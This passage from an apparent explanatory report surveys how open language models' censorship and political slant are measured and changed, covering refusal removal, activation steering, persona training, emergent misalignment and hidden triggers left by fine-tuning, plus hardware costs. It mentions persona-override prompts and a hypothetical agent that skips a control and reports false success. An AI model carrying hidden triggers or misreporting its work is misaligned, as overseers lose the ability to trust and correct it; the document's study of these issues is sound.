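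At least some of this behaviour seems to be tied to direct questions. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no evidence of censorship in either task. So R1 can process a text about a banned subject normally, though it would probably give a stock answer to a direct question about that subject. This suggests that DeepSeek's training taught R1 to answer direct questions about these subjects in a particular way. The results would be surprising if R1 lacked the relevant knowledge or always described such subjects in the Party's terms.

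Other slants probably have little to do with training to censor. *Model Audit* tested nine commercial models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, on 828 politically sensitive prompts in English and Chinese about the leaders and institutions of six countries. A judge compared each model's English and Chinese answers to the same question and chose the more favourable one. Every model was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

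The American companies had no obvious reason to train their models to do this, so the most likely cause is the Chinese text the models learnt from. This is consistent with earlier research, which found that models showed more censorship bias when prompted in the simplified characters used in mainland China than in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Neither result shows which version is fairer, since the English answers in *Model Audit* could be too harsh. But removing refusals would not fix this kind of slant, because the models were already answering.

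### Words that a model avoids

Slant can also affect the choice of a single word. A group called Morgin.ai wanted to make money on Polymarket by betting on which words Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, would say. It fine-tuned a supposedly uncensored model on her words to simulate her briefings, but the model kept replacing her more charged words with milder ones.

Morgin.ai says a model "flinches" if it gives a charged word only a fraction of the probability that a model trained on open data gives it (quoted by llmmadness in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*). In one example, after "The family faces immediate", Qwen gave "financial" a higher probability than the charged word "deportation".

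The group measured the effect in seven pretrained models from five laboratories and reports that it persists even in supposedly uncensored models. A test that counted only refusals would miss the effect.

It is hard to say how much any model flinches, because no word has a correct probability to use as a baseline. "Financial" is a reasonable word to follow "immediate", since the sentence could continue with "hardship". A model trained on open data gives "deportation" a probability learnt from its own training text, which may come from different years and kinds of publication than the other model's. A large gap therefore shows that the two models learnt different probabilities, but not that anyone suppressed a word or that the open-data model is less biased. Testing harmless words, such as the names of foods, would show how far the models differ when nobody has a reason to suppress anything.

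Comparing an uncensored model with its own original avoids this problem. Suppose the flinch at a word is the logarithm of the baseline's probability divided by the tested model's probability:

flinch = log(p_baseline / p_model)

Subtracting the original model's flinch from the altered copy's gives

log(p_baseline / p_altered) − log(p_baseline / p_original) = log(p_original / p_altered)

If the score works roughly this way, even a badly chosen baseline would cancel out when the two copies are compared. If both copies avoid charged words about equally, removing refusals has not restored those words. That would be unsurprising, because a model completing a sentence about a family was not refusing anything.

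The failed attempt to imitate Leavitt suggests that such habits can also survive some fine-tuning. But this was a single project, and more training or a wider range of training text might have worked.

### A student that didn't inherit its teacher's censorship

A study reported by Albergotti seems to point the other way. CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies and customises AI models for regulated industries, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American model from OpenAI, on a DeepSeek model's outputs and found that it did not copy the DeepSeek model's censorship. CTGT did not remove censorship from a Chinese model, although the article's headline says that such censorship "can be undone".

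CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gives the details in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post under the name cgorlla. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to improve GPT-OSS's work on finance problems. It then tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was about a subject sensitive in China, such as the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. The other was about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

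Pairing the prompts separates political censorship from general caution. Four AI models from different companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the scores within each pair:

gap = average(score on Chinese subject − score on matched subject)

A model that avoids talking about any famine would get similar scores for both prompts, so its gap would be close to zero. On the main political questions, the DeepSeek teacher had a gap of 45.45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of its starting model's. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

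The measurement looks sound, but several people who replied to Gorlla's post thought the result was obvious. The training data contained no politically sensitive material about China, so the student had no censored answers to imitate. Gorlla answered that data on the question was still worth having. The study tested for "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. For example, Minder and colleagues' model came to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. Earlier research had found this effect only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely related weights, and GPT-OSS and DeepSeek did not.

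This is somewhat reassuring for a bank that trains an American model on a Chinese model's solutions to options-pricing problems. The study is less informative about training on the Chinese model's analysis of China's property market, the kind of subject that Gorlla says worries financial firms. Albergotti also mentions models built from those of Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, but the study covers only one pair of models, with a DeepSeek model as the teacher. CTGT sells customised models to businesses and may benefit if clients worry less about this technique, although Albergotti reports that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones.

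Censorship transfers easily when the training data contains it. Naseh and colleagues added ten of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a small Qwen model's training data, and the model then censored 82 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. When they replaced the ten answers with a single standard refusal, the figure rose to 98.5 per cent. Adding more censored answers also made the model censor more questions on other sensitive subjects, which it had not been trained to avoid.

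### Why the results can agree

Treating refusals, trained falsehoods and habits from pretraining as separate things makes these results easier to reconcile. The invented miners' strike, which ended with its leaders' arrest, shows how each might appear.

| What the model learnt | Its answer about the strike | Effect of removing refusals | What else may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse | "I can't discuss that." | The model usually answers, truthfully or not | Training on answers, or sometimes a different prompt |
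| A false answer, during post-training | "Nobody was arrested." | Often small, because the model was already answering | Training on true answers or on honesty in general |
| A habit, during pretraining | "The authorities took measures to restore order." | Probably little or none | Training on a lot of different text |

Refusals are relatively easy to remove because they are uniform. A model can decline many different questions in nearly the same words, and one direction in its activations may control most of these responses. This uniformity probably also explains why ten identical refusals had more effect on Naseh and colleagues' model than ten varied stock answers.

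A trained falsehood is harder to remove than a refusal, because each subject has its own false story. But the model may still know the true account. R1 could give fuller answers when it was made to reason, and the small Qwen model that Casademunt and colleagues tested stated far more of the censored facts after general training in honesty. Perplexity trained R1 on new answers about the censored subjects, which can replace falsehoods as well as refusals, but the model may then learn the mistakes and preferences of whatever source supplied those answers.

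When the slant is a habit from pretraining, the model may have no better answer to reveal. If nearly every article in its training data described the arrests as measures to restore order, it learnt to describe them that way too. Developers could train it on other accounts, but they would first have to notice the habit, which might appear in thousands of subjects that nobody had thought to list.

The starting model matters too. CTGT's student started with no Chinese censorship, and its finance training did not add any. Japanese companies have started with Chinese models instead and retrained them for their own market. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some of these models kept what it calls Chinese political correctness. The companies were probably more interested in good Japanese than in correcting accounts of Chinese politics. If so, both studies suggest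 that training on unrelated material tends to leave a model's political tendencies unchanged.

A single answer can involve all three. A model might refuse to discuss the strike at first, deny the arrests once it can no longer refuse, and then call them "measures" after someone trains it to admit they happened. This is probably why *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". According to the paper, one group edited or compressed the weights most associated with censorship and reported that the model then answered sensitive questions while largely keeping its benchmark scores. Those results show that the refusals can be removed without much damage to other abilities, but whether the answers are fair has to be tested separately.

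Someone who downloads an "uncensored" model can do this by putting the same questions to the original and the altered copy, then counting refusals, checking facts and comparing the wording. If the refusals disappear but the copy's answers still deny the arrests, it needs training on better answers. If its answers acknowledge the arrests but always use the government's phrase for them, that wording may well come from pretraining, and comparing the copy with the base model could help confirm this. One of the people replying to Gorlla raised a more basic limit. A developer can leave a subject out of the pretraining data altogether, and a model trained on no text about the arrests cannot describe them accurately even after its refusals are removed, and may make something up instead.

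## Can users give a model values of their own?

Removing refusals only exposes what a model has already learnt. Users who want new behaviour, such as giving both sides of an argument, have to add it themselves. They can write an instruction, steer the model's activations or fine-tune its weights.

| | Written instruction | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads before the conversation | The activations, while the model runs | The weights |
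| Data | None, or a few sample answers | Contrasting examples, from dozens to thousands | Dozens to tens of thousands of examples |
| Skill | Clear writing | Programming, and patience in tuning the strength | Programming, and judgement about data and settings |
| How long it lasts | While the instruction is in the prompt | While the software applies it | Until someone trains the model further |
| How to check it | Compare answers with and without it | Compare several strengths | Test new questions and unrelated tasks |

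*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as local and reversible, because the model file stays the same. A LoRA is nearly as easy to undo if the user keeps it in a separate file.

### Writing an instruction

An ordinary user can type "Give the strongest case for each side" into the system prompt and see the effect within minutes. A few sample answers often make the request clearer. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, so an instruction is a sensible first attempt and a good baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

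An instruction's main weakness is that later text can override it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 personas, such as sarcastic, remorseful and loving, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked each model 500 questions, then repeated the questions with an added request to drop the persona, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They used eight such requests and trained a classifier to identify the persona from the answer.

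Personas created by a system prompt often disappeared, leaving the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas held up best on average.

Many users can accept this weakness, because few visitors would ask, for example, a library's chatbot to reveal its real self. It matters more when the people talking to the model may want to undo its values, as they might in a political dispute.

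### Steering political answers

Most experiments on steering political views use small open models. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They first looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best separated the two kinds of text. The best head did so with 90 per cent accuracy. For each of the top 256 heads, a quarter of the total, they calculated the difference between the average liberal and conservative activations and added it to the head's output:

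h′ = h + ασv

Here v is the direction scaled to unit length, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α is the strength of the push. In the main experiment α was 25, so the push was 25 times the usual spread.

The researchers measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. They introduced the statements in 11 ways, and steering moved the model's average position as intended each time. The English steering directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

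Steering made many more answers unusable in some languages than in English, where almost every answer remained usable. At the same strength, steering towards liberal views in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test. Steering towards conservative views in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. With so many answers missing, a model's average position means little.

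Other researchers have tried to make models more neutral. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, report reducing bias by up to 60 per cent on social issues and about 30 per cent on economic ones. They worked with 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral and DeepSeek in English, Urdu and Punjabi. For social issues, their bias score was essentially

bias = (p − c) / (p + c)

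where p counts words such as "equality" and "diversity", and c counts words such as "traditional" and "heritage". An answer with three progressive words and one conservative word scores 0.5. But an answer that ridicules equality scores the same as one that praises it, and an answer that uses none of the listed words scores zero. Steering could therefore appear to work just by making the model vague.

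Their quality score measures an answer's length, vocabulary and grammar, but not its accuracy. Even this limited score dropped on economic questions in Punjabi. In a separate test in Urdu, a classifier rated the models' stances on a scale from −10 to 10. Steering moved Mistral's economic score from 2.5 to 0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. It moved DeepSeek's economic score from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2. These are real shifts, but both models started fairly close to 0.

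A steering direction found in one language may not suit another. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured the political leaning of answers in 33 languages, then steered two models after rotating each language's activations to line up with the English ones. They also weakened the steering when the model was uncertain about its next word. The average scores for most languages moved close to neutral. They acknowledge that using English as the reference may import English-speaking political assumptions.

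A neutral average is also a poor definition of even-handedness. A model would average zero if it took extreme left-wing positions on half the statements and extreme right-wing positions on the other half, or if it answered at random.

"Left" and "right" can also combine positions on several separate political questions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In an early layer of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for favouring authority over civil liberty. In a much later layer, the similarity was −0.17. Someone who steered towards equality at the early layer might therefore also make the model more authoritarian.

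Hu and colleagues' examples show how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. They asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth and steered it toward the political right. At a strength of 1.5, it defended inheritance but still mentioned concerns, and at 2.5 its sentences became less coherent. When they steered it against higher taxes on the rich, a negative answer became the most likely in the later layers, but the last two layers replaced it with the start of a noncommittal reply. The steering may have been working against post-training that taught the model to avoid taking sides.

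*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found the same kind of limit across 50 behaviours. As the steering strength increased, the target trait became more pronounced up to a point and then faded. How well a direction separated the examples did not predict how well it steered the model, so users have to test each direction by reading the model's output.

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates much of the work by turning any labelled dataset into a steering direction. Across three open models, the best version of the method produced effects of 10.1 per cent on bias tasks and 5.2 per cent on morality tasks, and it added to the gains from fine-tuning. It didn't improve performance on intelligence tasks. Steering can therefore supplement the other two methods, though its effect on morality tasks was modest.

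### Persona vectors and trained characters

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control character traits without retraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The software uses the description to produce activations with and without the trait, then subtracts one average from the other, as in the calculation of a refusal direction. Users can steer the model with the resulting vector.

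Users can also measure a trait with a persona vector. Someone who fine-tunes a model on legal advice could compare its projection on a flattery vector before and after training to see whether it has become more flattering. Maiya and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that general ability tends to fall as steering with a persona vector gets stronger, as it does with steering in general.

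Maiya and colleagues instead trained the character into the weights and published their code, data and models. Companies such as Anthropic already train their models' characters but don't disclose the full method. Maiya and colleagues' method starts with a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous character, for example, includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease the user gently.

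A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own, mainly by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p_new(chosen) / p_old(chosen)) − log(p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected)) ] )

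Here p_old is the probability that the model gave an answer before training, p_new is its current probability, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss.

In the next stage, the partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it again on these 12,000 texts. Both stages use LoRA.

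| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged more coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Persona recognisable after an out-of-character first answer, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, with both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The last two rows give F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a persona the classifier caught with how often it was right when it identified that persona. The maximum score is 1. In this test, the untrained model wrote the first answer and the trained one continued the conversation. The second stage clearly helped the character persist. The coherence results are less certain because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers used in training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias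 and circularity, and recommend human raters.

They also measured which traits a model prefers to express. They gave it a choice of two traits at a time from a list of about 150, told it not to reveal its choice, and had a judge infer the choice from its answer. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The training also suppressed opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned, so it did more than teach the models to repeat the ten statements.

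Training a model to have a new character does not necessarily change its values. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused curtly, and the sarcastic, casual, poetic and caring versions also refused, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing "manner over content". A user who objects to what a model refuses may therefore change only the tone of its refusals.

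The researchers conclude that the training had little effect on general ability, except for a persona designed to give subtly harmful advice. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 per cent with the loving one. Both drops are several times the margin of error. Many users would not want a kinder model if it repeated more falsehoods.

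A model's values depend on the training algorithm as well as the examples. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different preference-training algorithms gave models different values even when the preference data stayed the same. Two groups that agree on every example could therefore get models with different values if they use different algorithms.

### When narrow training spreads

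Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues described in 2025. This is a serious risk for anyone who tests a model only on the subject it was fine-tuned on.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the cause by using sparse autoencoders to compare four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those linked to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature made a normal model give misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases, and steering could return a misaligned model almost to its original rate. The 62 per cent figure doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning causes the problem.

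Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. The format of training data can therefore matter as much as its subject, and most people would write questions and answers to train a chatbot.

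Training data can have wide effects without being harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on defensible answers about economics that leaned left or right. Its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction. Some went much further than the training data, endorsing political violence or a link between race and IQ. Training on food safety made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs about health.

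GPT-4.1 is a closed model, but seemingly unrelated training has also changed an open model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one trained to prefer coastal American sports teams and the other southern ones. Their answers to nine political questions changed, occasionally to radical positions, and the paper finds no clear reason for the particular changes. The result shows that an apparently harmless dataset can affect a model's politics, though nine questions are too few to describe those politics fully.

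Graham and colleagues found that putting the same examples in the prompt, without any training, indicated the direction of the later shift, although fine-tuning pushed it further. This suggests that before paying for training, a user could get some warning of the shift by pasting a few examples into the prompt and asking about unrelated subjects.

Several methods reduce emergent misalignment during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) got the best overall results by adding safety examples to the training data, chosen because an aligned and a misaligned model differ most in their predictions on them. In inoculation prompting, the trainer puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the bad examples, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.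 *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a model's reports about itself worked better than inoculation or adding harmless examples. That comparison used GPT-4.1 and one dataset about unpopular aesthetic tastes.

These defences can also make the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, but shows that common fixes can leave bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. The user's model would then pass ordinary tests despite having a hidden trigger. When the prompt included the inoculation instruction itself, the unwanted trait could be stronger than in a model trained without inoculation.

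### Whether the change lasts

People often fine-tune a model again to update it or teach it a new task. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models then tend to return to what they learnt in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity.

They derive this by treating a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, they predict that its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

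|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in how well the model fits it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the disturbance changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

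In their main experiment, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive or safe training did better at first, but their performance fell faster after a little training on the opposite examples. The decline later slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

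They also tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than forward to a later one. They saved copies at successive stages, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and vice versa. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different answers, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

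*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the main finding. Models quickly returned to their baseline when the training was reversed, no matter how long the first round had lasted. If that holds generally, a user can't protect a new value from later opposing training just by training the model on it for longer.

The theory is less well supported than these experiments. It treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, but a user normally fine-tunes a finished model without any of its pretraining text. Ji and colleagues also say that they assumed a particular distribution for the data and did not test elasticity over a model's whole development.

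The experiments mostly used training that directly opposed the first round, which is harsher than most updates. Unrelated retraining may do less damage. Ito and Takaguchi found, for example, that some Japanese companies' models kept a Chinese political slant after retraining for the Japanese market. This is a counterexample to elasticity only if the slant came from post-training, because elasticity predicts that a slant from pretraining would survive. Users should still rerun their tests after each new round of training, even if it covers an unrelated subject.

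### A village tries to make a model even-handed

Suppose a village is divided over a plan to build a solar farm on common grazing land. A community group wants a chatbot on its website that answers questions about the plan without favouring either side. One of its volunteers can program.

The group should start with an instruction, partly because an open model probably has no information about the village. The volunteers can use the system prompt to provide the planned size of the site, who has grazing rights, what the developer has offered, and each side's main arguments. They can also instruct the model to indicate when it lacks the information to answer. They then ask 50 questions and read the answers. If both sides are satisfied, the group has no good reason to fine-tune.

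Perhaps they find that the model presents the solar farm as progress and its opponents as people who dislike change. They rewrite the instruction several times, but the tone keeps returning in long conversations, so they decide to fine-tune the model.

They write 400 questions in 200 mirrored pairs, such as a request for a letter to the council supporting the plan and a request for one opposing it. Even-handedness depends mainly on how the answers compare, so they can learn little about it from one good letter. A supporter and an opponent of the plan have to approve both letters in each pair. The work is slow because they disagree about whether "industrial" is a fair description of the site. They have to settle this themselves, since the model will learn whatever they choose.

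The volunteer trains a LoRA on 150 pairs and keeps the other 50 for testing. A few hundred examples may well be enough to change the answers, given how few Naseh and colleagues needed to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan. The facts should stay in the system prompt, where the group can correct them when the plan changes.

Supporters and opponents then rate each pair of test answers from −2 (favours the opponents) to 2 (favours the supporters). The group should report the two panels' averages separately. If supporters average −1 and opponents average 1, the overall average is zero even though each panel thinks the model favours the other side.

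If neither panel finds a lopsided pair among the 50, the group can be 95 per cent confident, by the formula in the first section, that fewer than about 6 per cent of such pairs are lopsided. That figure applies only to questions like the ones the volunteers wrote. They wrote the test and training questions together, so the two sets share concerns and phrasing. The model could have learnt to answer this group's questions without becoming more even-handed about anything else.

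The group needs a test set written by people who haven't seen the training examples. It should include questions from teenagers, graziers and angry people, in any language residents speak at home. Some should concern a subject the training left out, such as compensation. No published benchmark covers this village, and a general test of political balance would not show whether the model is fair to its graziers. The group could ask the library to collect questions from residents and withhold them until training ends. Each set works best the first time it is used, because if the group adjusts the model after seeing the results, those questions in effect become part of the training.

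Even a good sealed set can't include events that haven't happened. If a study next spring finds that the site floods, residents will ask about it, and the model will have no approved answer to imitate. It should still present both sides if it has acquired a stable tendency to do so, but it may return to its old tone if it has learnt only the approved answers. The group can test for this in advance by inventing a few developments, adding them to the system prompt and asking both panels to rate the answers.

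The group also has to check subjects it never meant to change. Its examples concern energy, farming and property, and Graham and colleagues' results suggest that what a model learns about such subjects can spread to others. The volunteer can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about crime, religion and national politics, and use Kröger and Barkett's test to see whether the answers have shifted. Both panels should also rate the original model, given the best written instruction, on the same sealed questions. If it does as well as the fine-tuned model, the group can discard the LoRA and keep the instruction.

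## Who can run these methods, and on which copy of the model?

If the village group decides to fine-tune a model, its volunteer first needs a machine that can hold one. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's memory, preferably that of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI calculation. The amount is easy to estimate:

bytes of memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

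Developers have usually released weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but changes it slightly.

### What fits on which machine

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
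| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 397 GB | 199 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 800 GB |

A running model also needs working memory for the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1 GB.

DeepSeek V4 Pro consists largely of separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. SemiAnalysis reports that the model uses 49 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts. The 3.2 TB figure is calculated rather than the size of the released files, since SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek distributes the experts at 4 bits per parameter and most other parameters at 8.

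Ordinary laptops can hold only the smallest of these models. Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* reports that 16 GB became the usual minimum for a new laptop in 2024, but machines with 8 GB returned in 2026. On an 8 GB Dell XPS 13, background processes took up 80 per cent of the memory as soon as Windows started, leaving about 1.6 GB, which is too little for an 8-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. The 16 GB version costs $200 more, at $899, and should have room for that model at 4 bits but not at 16 bits. Its 256 GB of storage is too small for the file of a 4-bit V4 Pro.

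Memory is also becoming more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* reports that, according to one laptop maker, memory modules cost six times as much as in July 2025. IDC (2025), a market research firm, saw many higher-end computers moving to 32 GB or more, but two months later IDC (2026) warned that basic models could ship with less memory than before. ConsumerAffairs' *AI boom is creating a chip shortage* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that computer prices will rise about 17 per cent in 2026. Chipmakers are prioritising AI data centres, so the growth of AI is making it harder for people to run models at home.

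The alternative is to rent GPUs by the hour. NVIDIA (2026), the largest maker of these chips, publishes its own compressed copies of V4 Pro and has run one on four of its GB300 GPUs, which have roughly 280 GB of memory each. If each GPU rented for $5 an hour (an invented figure), a 40-hour audit on four of them would cost $800. A newspaper could afford that, but few people would pay it out of curiosity.

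### What fine-tuning and reading activations add

Training needs much more memory than running a model. In a common set-up, full fine-tuning stores each parameter and its gradient at 16 bits, plus three 32-bit numbers that the training program uses to update the parameter. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 25.6 TB for V4 Pro. Holding 25.6 TB would take about 90 GB300 GPUs, which would cost $450 an hour at the invented price.

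LoRA avoids most of this because the original weights don't change. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training an add-on with 1 per cent as many parameters takes about 1.3 GB of memory on top of the 16 GB for the model. Storing the original weights at 4 bits each reduces the total to about 5.3 GB. Intermediate results take up more memory, depending on how long the examples are, but the village volunteer could probably manage with one good gaming graphics card.

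Reading activations can take very little memory. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits takes up about 8 kilobytes, so one from each of 1,000 prompts takes up 8 megabytes. That is enough to compute a refusal direction, which helps explain how Leung could repeat Arditi and colleagues' experiment on a card with 8 GB. Training a crosscoder takes far more. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, which would fill about 1.6 TB if saved. The two 8-billion-parameter models need 32 GB of memory at 16 bits, and training a crosscoder the size of theirs adds roughly another 33 GB.

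Memory limits affect professional researchers too. Casademunt and colleagues restricted their main experiments to models that fit on one GPU. For much larger models, they left out every method that required loading the model on a GPU, such as steering and fine-tuning. They therefore audited some of the most capable open models much as they would have audited closed ones, although anyone may download the weights. This limited their audit less than it might have, since prompts alone recovered most of the censored facts. Someone who wants to change such a model's values permanently has no substitute that requires as little hardware.

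### Tools that reduce the skill needed

Some groups publish ready-made dictionaries of sparse autoencoder features, so auditors don't have to train their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B. A dictionary works reliably only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so none of these would help someone audit R1. Using a dictionary directly also takes some programming.

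On Neuronpedia, a public website, users can search for features by topic, read the passages that activate each one most, and steer some models, all without programming. An ordinary user could look for a feature related to strikes within minutes. The site offers mainly small models, and only ones for which someone has already trained a dictionary.

The visitor still needs the judgement to distrust the labels. A feature labelled "labour unrest" might respond to every article about strikes without affecting whose side the model takes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) deals with this problem. Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are for changing a model. An earlier paper, *AxBench*, claims in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can do better than the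 simple methods.

Other services supply the hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Rager and colleagues used, lets researchers read and alter the activations of models that run on its own machines. Commercial services offer hardware for fine-tuning. One of them, Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, trains LoRAs on open models from families such as Qwen and Llama. Both Tinker and the Fabric cover only the models their operators choose to host, and users of both need to write Python. The group would still have to do the hardest part of the village's project itself, which is deciding whether "industrial" is a fair description of the solar farm.

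AI agents that write code may make these methods even easier to use. A user can describe an experiment in ordinary language and have an agent write the script for any open model. Casademunt and colleagues also mention Petri and Bloom, tools that use AI agents to test a model's behaviour in many long conversations. These tools only need to send the model messages, so they work on models too large to run on the auditor's own machine.

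Users still need to be able to judge whether an experiment was done well. An agent asked to find a refusal direction might compute one from eight pairs of prompts, leave out the random control and report success. A user who didn't know how much Frank's results depended on the number of pairs would have no reason to object. Agents can also misread good evidence, as the investigating agent in AuditBench did with a correct clue from autoencoder features.

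No published study seems to have tested whether non-experts can use any of these tools to find a model's hidden values. Leung's reproduction shows that a newcomer can do careful work, but he could program, chose the project himself and was repeating a known result. A proper test could give members of the public the AuditBench models and a chat window, let half of them also use a site like Neuronpedia, and count how many in each group found the planted behaviour. The extra tool could easily distract people, as it often distracted the AI investigator.

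### A censored copy of an uncensored model

People who can't afford the memory for a 16-bit model usually run a compressed copy, and so do many companies that want to save money. Developers and researchers often test the 16-bit version and assume that the results also apply to compressed copies.

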